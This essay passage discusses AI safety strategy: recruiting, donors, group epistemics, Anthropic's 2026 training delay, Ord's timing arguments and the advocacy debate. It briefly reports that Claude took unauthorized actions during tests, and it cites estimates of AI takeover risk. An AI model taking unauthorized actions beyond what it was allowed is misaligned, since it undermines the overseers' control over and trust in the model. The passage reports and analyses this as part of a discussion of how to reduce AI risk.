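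Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends putting careful people inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

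Employees can also put pressure on the whole industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Bostrom hoped that early recruits would have this kind of influence, although it's unclear how many of the signatories came through capacity-building programmes.

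### Donors

Bostrom wanted a network of donors who were devoted to rational philanthropy, informed about existential risk and good at judging what would reduce it. He thought the earliest donors mattered most, because they could shape the field's culture before the usual self-interested motives took over.

Bostrom himself relied partly on personal contacts to find money. According to *The misfit prodigy*, a chapter in the book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that the writer and philanthropist James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Thiel, another early donor to the field, put money into both studying the danger and building AI.

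Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to fit Bostrom's description unusually well. He had made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, publicly supported effective altruism and funded work on existential risk. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In Bergal's 2023 survey, seven people still listed FTX's philanthropic arm among their top four influences. Bergal counts Bankman-Fried's actions among the field's substantial harms, but her best guess is that the field's work has been very positive overall.

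Bostrom's criteria would probably not have ruled out Bankman-Fried, who knew the arguments and professed the right aims. Neither fact revealed how he treated his customers' money. The case suggests a more ordinary test for donors, which is whether someone independent has checked their accounts.

It is also unclear how much the movement's donors and advisers know. One person interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said none of the main advocates for its causes had an academic or professional background in them, but thought the advocates had largely made up for this. In 2012 the charity Giving What We Can publicly revised its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness after outside reviewers found serious errors in the figures behind it.

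Donors to AI safety will seldom be corrected so clearly, because some of the harms they want to prevent may only appear in the future, as Campos and Schiff point out. If one foundation funds a large share of the programmes, its mistakes can also spread widely, and the people best placed to notice them may depend on its money.

One commenter under Bergal's post expects donors connected with Anthropic to provide much more money soon, making good people and projects scarcer than funding. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company made its stock market debut in November 2026. Such donors may understand AI very well and make the field less dependent on its existing funders. But as long as they hold shares, their wealth will depend on an AI company's success, and Bostrom had hoped the field's culture would form before such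 interests became important.

### Hearing bad news and keeping secrets

Social epistemology is how well a group finds, shares and acts on the truth, including unwelcome truth. Bostrom considered it important both for the AI field and for its leading projects. The culture around AI safety that Campos and Schiff describe looks promising in this respect, because its members value openness to inconvenient truths, high standards of argument and quantitative reasoning.

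Campos and Schiff cite critics who call the same culture a "near-monoculture". Bostrom's advice may encourage this, because recruits who attract people like themselves are likely to share blind spots as well as virtues. People who have read the same books can check one another's reasoning quickly, but they may all miss an assumption the books share. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems.

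Recruitment has since broadened. Bergal says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, while newcomers now often encounter the field directly. She would like to fund more events that bring opposing camps together. In the comments, another reader wrote that recruiters were now looking for policy researchers, managers and communicators as well as scientists, and mentioned two public health doctors who do exceptional work on AI risk. But another commenter had met dozens of people in other worthwhile careers who felt pressure to move to AI regardless of their skills.

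Bostrom considers keeping dangerous information secret part of good social epistemology, and he thought academics might find this hard because they are used to publishing everything. But outsiders can't correct mistakes they never see. One compromise is to give a few outsiders access. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who can see roughly what employees see and can examine its safety practices without making every detail public.

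### The samurai and the octopus

Bostrom imagines a project that has spent millions of dollars and years of work on a prototype AI. The prototype is finally making progress and may soon become useful and profitable. Then somebody discovers a crucial consideration suggesting that a completely different approach would be a bit safer.

The project can abandon its design and all the progress it has made, or its members can find reasons to doubt the argument. Bostrom would much prefer a developer that reliably abandoned its design, but he admits it is hard to build institutions willing to destroy themselves over uncertain and speculative reasoning.

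MIRI once made a reversal of this kind. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of superintelligence. According to Campos and Schiff, it began working on the dangers instead in 2005, after its staff realised that superintelligence might cause human extinction. But MIRI was a small organisation with a few private donors, so changing course was far easier than it would be for a large AI company today.

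Abandoning a design can also be the wrong choice. Suppose the current design has a 10% risk of catastrophe and the safer one 8%, but there is a probability *r* that a careless rival, whose design has a 20% risk, will finish first during the switch. The total risk after switching is 8 + 12*r* per cent, which is more than 10% if *r* is above one in six. But people looking for an excuse to continue could use the same calculation and choose a high value for *r*.

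Anthropic's decisions in 2026 offer a rough comparison with Bostrom's dilemma. The first came after its AI model, Claude, took unauthorised actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but companies needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

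Later that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had become convinced in recent months that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of AI's capabilities. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

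Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Other research and development continues while pretraining is delayed.

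Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland's group predicts that keeping this up throughout the intelligence explosion would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

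A delay that barely changes the date may still be useful if the next model is better aligned and harder to steal, but outsiders can't easily check this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public announcement.

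Anthropic accepted some delay without waiting for another accident, so it did not simply explain the danger away. But it kept its basic strategy of building advanced AI carefully while others build it too. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He believes safe development is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

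The AI Futures Project thinks there is already enough reason to change course. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so companies should pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. If this is right, Anthropic is in much the same position as Bostrom's imaginary project and has not given up its design, though it has no reason to if Amodei is right. Bostrom's dilemma begins after the crucial consideration has been discovered, but here the two sides disagree about whether there is one, and Amodei's promise to stop leaves Anthropic to decide whether there is.

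## When preparation should give way to direct action

Strategic analysis and capacity-building both produce their benefits later, so their value depends on how much time is left before superintelligence. It also depends on whether anyone knows of direct work that would do good. When Bostrom wrote his chapter, superintelligence seemed distant and good direct work was hard to identify. By 2026, people in the field disagreed about both points.

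### Ord's advice for the decade after 2014

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason to delay work and four to start early. The reason to delay is nearsightedness, meaning that people can aim the same effort better when the threat is closer. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

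The first reason to start early is course setting, which means finding a better direction and switching to it. The second is self-improvement, a lasting gain in skill, influence or efficiency. A degree, for example, is worth more at the start of a career than at the end. The third is growth, which means using labour now to get more of it later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours of work. But growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

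The last reason is serial depth, the number of steps that people must complete one after another. If a problem needs a long chain of discoveries, adding researchers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this reason, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Course setting is close to Bostrom's strategic analysis, while self-improvement and growth are forms of capacity-building. Ord recommended putting more effort into all three over the following decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. With that much time left, he found it plausible that research on specific risks was worth less than a tenth as much as it would be later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a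 risk was credible, win academic respect or keep a movement going.

That decade has now passed. In 2026 the EA Forum featured its repost of the Global Priorities Project essay and asked whether effective altruists should have put more into funding, power, general skills and community. One reader thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times drained people and money from its best sources of growth. Even if that is right, it may now be too late to catch up.

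### A break-even point for recruiting

Suppose there are *T* years left. A worker can spend the first year on direct work or on recruiting *r* people, who start *d* years after that year ends. Each recruit then works for *T* − 1 − *d* years, so recruiting is better if *r*(*T* − 1 − *d*) is more than 1. The table gives the number of recruits needed to break even.

| Years left | Recruits start after 1 year | Recruits start after 6 months |
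|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Never breaks even | 2 |

With ten years left and a one-year delay before recruits start work, a one-in-eight chance of gaining a single recruit is enough to justify recruiting. With three years left, the worker must expect to gain at least one recruit, and with two years left, recruits arrive too late to contribute.

The model assumes that every year of work is equally valuable, no matter who does it or when. It also assumes that the recruits would not have joined anyway, that they recruit nobody themselves, and that the worker does direct work after the first year in either case. If half the recruits would have joined anyway, the numbers in the table double.

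The assumption that direct work is worth the same now as later matters most. If direct work now is worth a tenth of direct work later, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, the break-even point with ten years left and a one-year delay falls from 0.125 to 0.0125. If a year of work now is worth three later years, because few people are doing it yet, the break-even point rises to 0.375. The case for recruiting therefore depends heavily on whether anyone knows what direct work to do.

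### How the two priorities pulled apart

In 2017, the people recruiting for AI policy and strategy did not think they knew when preparation should give way to direct action. Carrick Flynn wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) after more than a year as the main recruiter for Bostrom's institute. He thought the field was short of "disentanglement research", his name for turning huge, vague questions into ones that ordinary specialists can study. He wrote that few people could do it (he had tried and failed) and that the only good way to identify them was by their past successes.

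Flynn thought most policy work had to wait for this research, because it is hard to reverse a law you have just lobbied for, and easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He could name only three or four robust recommendations for governments, such as funding safety research and avoiding arms races. Most recruits therefore had nothing useful to do yet, and the field's few organisations had too few managers to take them on. He advised people to build their skills, find influential jobs, especially in the US government, and be ready to act when the direction became clear. His post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence only of what a well-placed person believed in 2017.

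One commenter warned Flynn that if careful people offered no policies, less careful people would, and would gain influence that way. Another doubted that anyone could work out from first principles how governments and companies behave. This commenter wrote that ten clever effective altruists theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. If so, people have to learn some of the strategy by doing the work that Flynn wanted to postpone.

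Funders had a similar problem. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Open Philanthropy asked, for example, whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. It also showed how such doubts lower a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. The foundation therefore concentrated on research, field-building, advice to decision-makers and the few policy goals it had come to trust.

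In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who led grantmaking in this area, explained why he still struggled to spend the money. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced colleagues, but they did not even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify the strategy without clearly succeeding.

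Muehlhauser suggested that most people build credibility and skills, or help others to do so, in time for a possible "AI crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed that if this happened before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Strategic analysts had not worked out what the new capacity should be used for, and he mostly recommended building more of it. That was reasonable if the crunch was decades away, but by his own estimate it could begin within four years.

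A commenter who had helped governments with long-term planning thought good goals were fairly easy to find. One was to equip the people in charge to make good decisions in a crisis, for instance by setting clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser replied that people had done such work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions. Some of those who rejected the commenter's kind of goal thought it unimportant rather than harmful, so they were applying Bostrom's test of importance, not objecting because of sign uncertainty.

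In 2022 the researcher Matthijs Maas asked whether clarity was what the field needed most. The field might need a well-grounded plan, a plan that everyone shares, or merely enough coordination that groups with different plans don't undermine each other's work. If coordination is enough, funders can support several plans at once without waiting for analysts to agree.

### Whether political will is the bottleneck

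By 2026 some people thought the waiting had gone on far too long. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that companies and governments are neglecting known safety measures. In SaferAI's ratings of risk management, Anthropic scored highest, with only 35%. A company that adopted every best practice found at any of its rivals would score 59%. These figures partly support the argument, since much of the improvement needs no new ideas. But they also suggest that full use of current practice would still leave a large gap.

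The post also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%. With the revised figure, a campaign that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would reduce the risk by about a quarter of a point, which is a lot for one campaign. However, Greenblatt's estimates only cover how much an agreement would reduce the risk, and nobody knows how much any campaign changes the chance of reaching one.

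CeSIA's head thinks extra work on advocacy would make a real difference because so few people do it. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the post recommends equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. It also cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The post concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. That is a good reason to fund several groups that seem to duplicate one another, but it also means that one extra advocate may achieve little alone.

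One alternative is to wait for an accident to alarm governments. CeSIA's head replies that people respond to a warning only if they already know what it means and what to do next. Open Philanthropy describes a case in which people were prepared. By the time the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations had already paid for research on the security of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, briefed two powerful senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus in the Senate within about a month. By 2013 their programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The case doesn't favour advocacy over research, because the preparation included a report as well as a private meeting with the senators.

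Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, fears that early regulation would lock in bad rules. CeSIA's head thinks the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and that if the chance is about one in two, inaction is far more dangerous. But a high risk also makes it worse to choose a policy that increases it, so the size of the risk doesn't show whether a particular policy helps. Richard Ngo's narrower worry is that raising the alarm without concrete proposals encourages races and new AI companies, as he thinks happened with OpenAI. The post's answer is that advocates now have specific requests, such as enforcing the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. That is a better reply than the appeal to high risk, because people can examine the likely effects of each request.

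### Telling lawmakers plainly

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that once someone tells them, persuading them to care is the easiest step. He complains that people in AI safety keep finding clever reasons to do something other than telling lawmakers, such as testing or interpreting AI models, or raising awareness without mentioning extinction.

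In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, although experts had told Alfour that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. One critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, close to the 33 that a parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots had attracted. The critic also looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that signing a statement is much easier than passing a law that costs companies a lot of money.

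Alfour answered that his main point was that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would listen to. The signatures support that, but they are weak evidence that his approach works better than the alternatives he criticises. He also thinks that, whatever the results, people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy have a duty to say so. Such candour probably passes Bostrom's test that the means used should be acceptable from many moral views, although Bostrom would still want to know its consequences.

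Other advocates disagree about which audiences should hear about extinction first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians but recommends starting with more familiar concerns with the public. It cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. So talking about extinction need not distract people from other problems, though it may not get them to write to their representatives.

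### Planning for an unknown deadline

CeSIA's head wants policymakers to hear that the danger may be only a few years away. Ord now thinks nobody can be confident about the date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. In August 2026 he gave Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours the same median, but said he couldn't rule out it being nine months away.

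Ord concludes that people should divide their efforts between early and late arrival. Governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, since the world will be least ready then. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk focus too much on early arrival and neglect work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of such AI arriving sooner at about one in five, so that risk reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

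The recruiting model gives a similar result. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that only two years are left and a four-in-five chance that ten are. With a one-year delay, each recruit would contribute an expected 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 years, and the break-even point is about 0.16 recruits, compared with 0.125 if ten years were certain. A modest chance of an early deadline therefore weakens the case for recruiting only slightly. The case is much weaker for someone who thinks two or three years is most likely.

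In 2014 Ord stressed that early direct work might be badly aimed, but in 2026 he adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later. This makes direct work more valuable now, sometimes by enough to outweigh the risk of a slow project finishing too late. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* distinguishes how likely a deadline is from how much difference effort would make if that deadline were real, which depends on the problem and the resources available.

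A late deadline would also change which direct work is useful. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may be leading and China may have overtaken the US in chips, so plans built around today's politicians and companies could be worthless. He also warns that people may dismiss campaigners who name a year if nothing happens by then. Campaigners can avoid this by telling officials that the danger could come soon, without predicting that it will.

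Recruits may have less time to contribute than the deadline suggests. In a comment on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 and thought that perhaps half the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The commenter would therefore put less effort into attracting beginners. If half of all recruits contribute nothing, the break-even point doubles, from 0.67 recruits to 1.33 with three years left and a six-month delay.

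Another reader replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation and what they could do about it, and very little from research. The first commenter agreed that the worry applied much less to policy and communications. Bergal answered that new people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year, so short timelines count mainly against programmes for schoolchildren. Her answer addresses the delay before recruits start, but not the possibility that AI will soon do their research better than they can.

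Staff at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, still favour building capacity. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance there, told Bergal that he would move a decent number of people from research and policy roles into capacity-building. His colleague Trevor Levin said the field was full of projects that needed a founder or a couple of great hires. These were personal opinions, not the foundation's policy, and Bergal had asked for them to support her case. In a February 2026 survey at a summit on existential security, AI safety leaders instead ranked advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

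Levin, however, sees good projects without enough people, whereas Muehlhauser in 2021 could not find enough good projects to fund. If Levin is right, recruiting and direct work conflict less, because a new recruit can join an existing project instead of waiting for someone to discover what needs doing. When time is short, the best recruits would then be experienced people who can start within months, such as a former legislative aide who knows how to get a bill passed.
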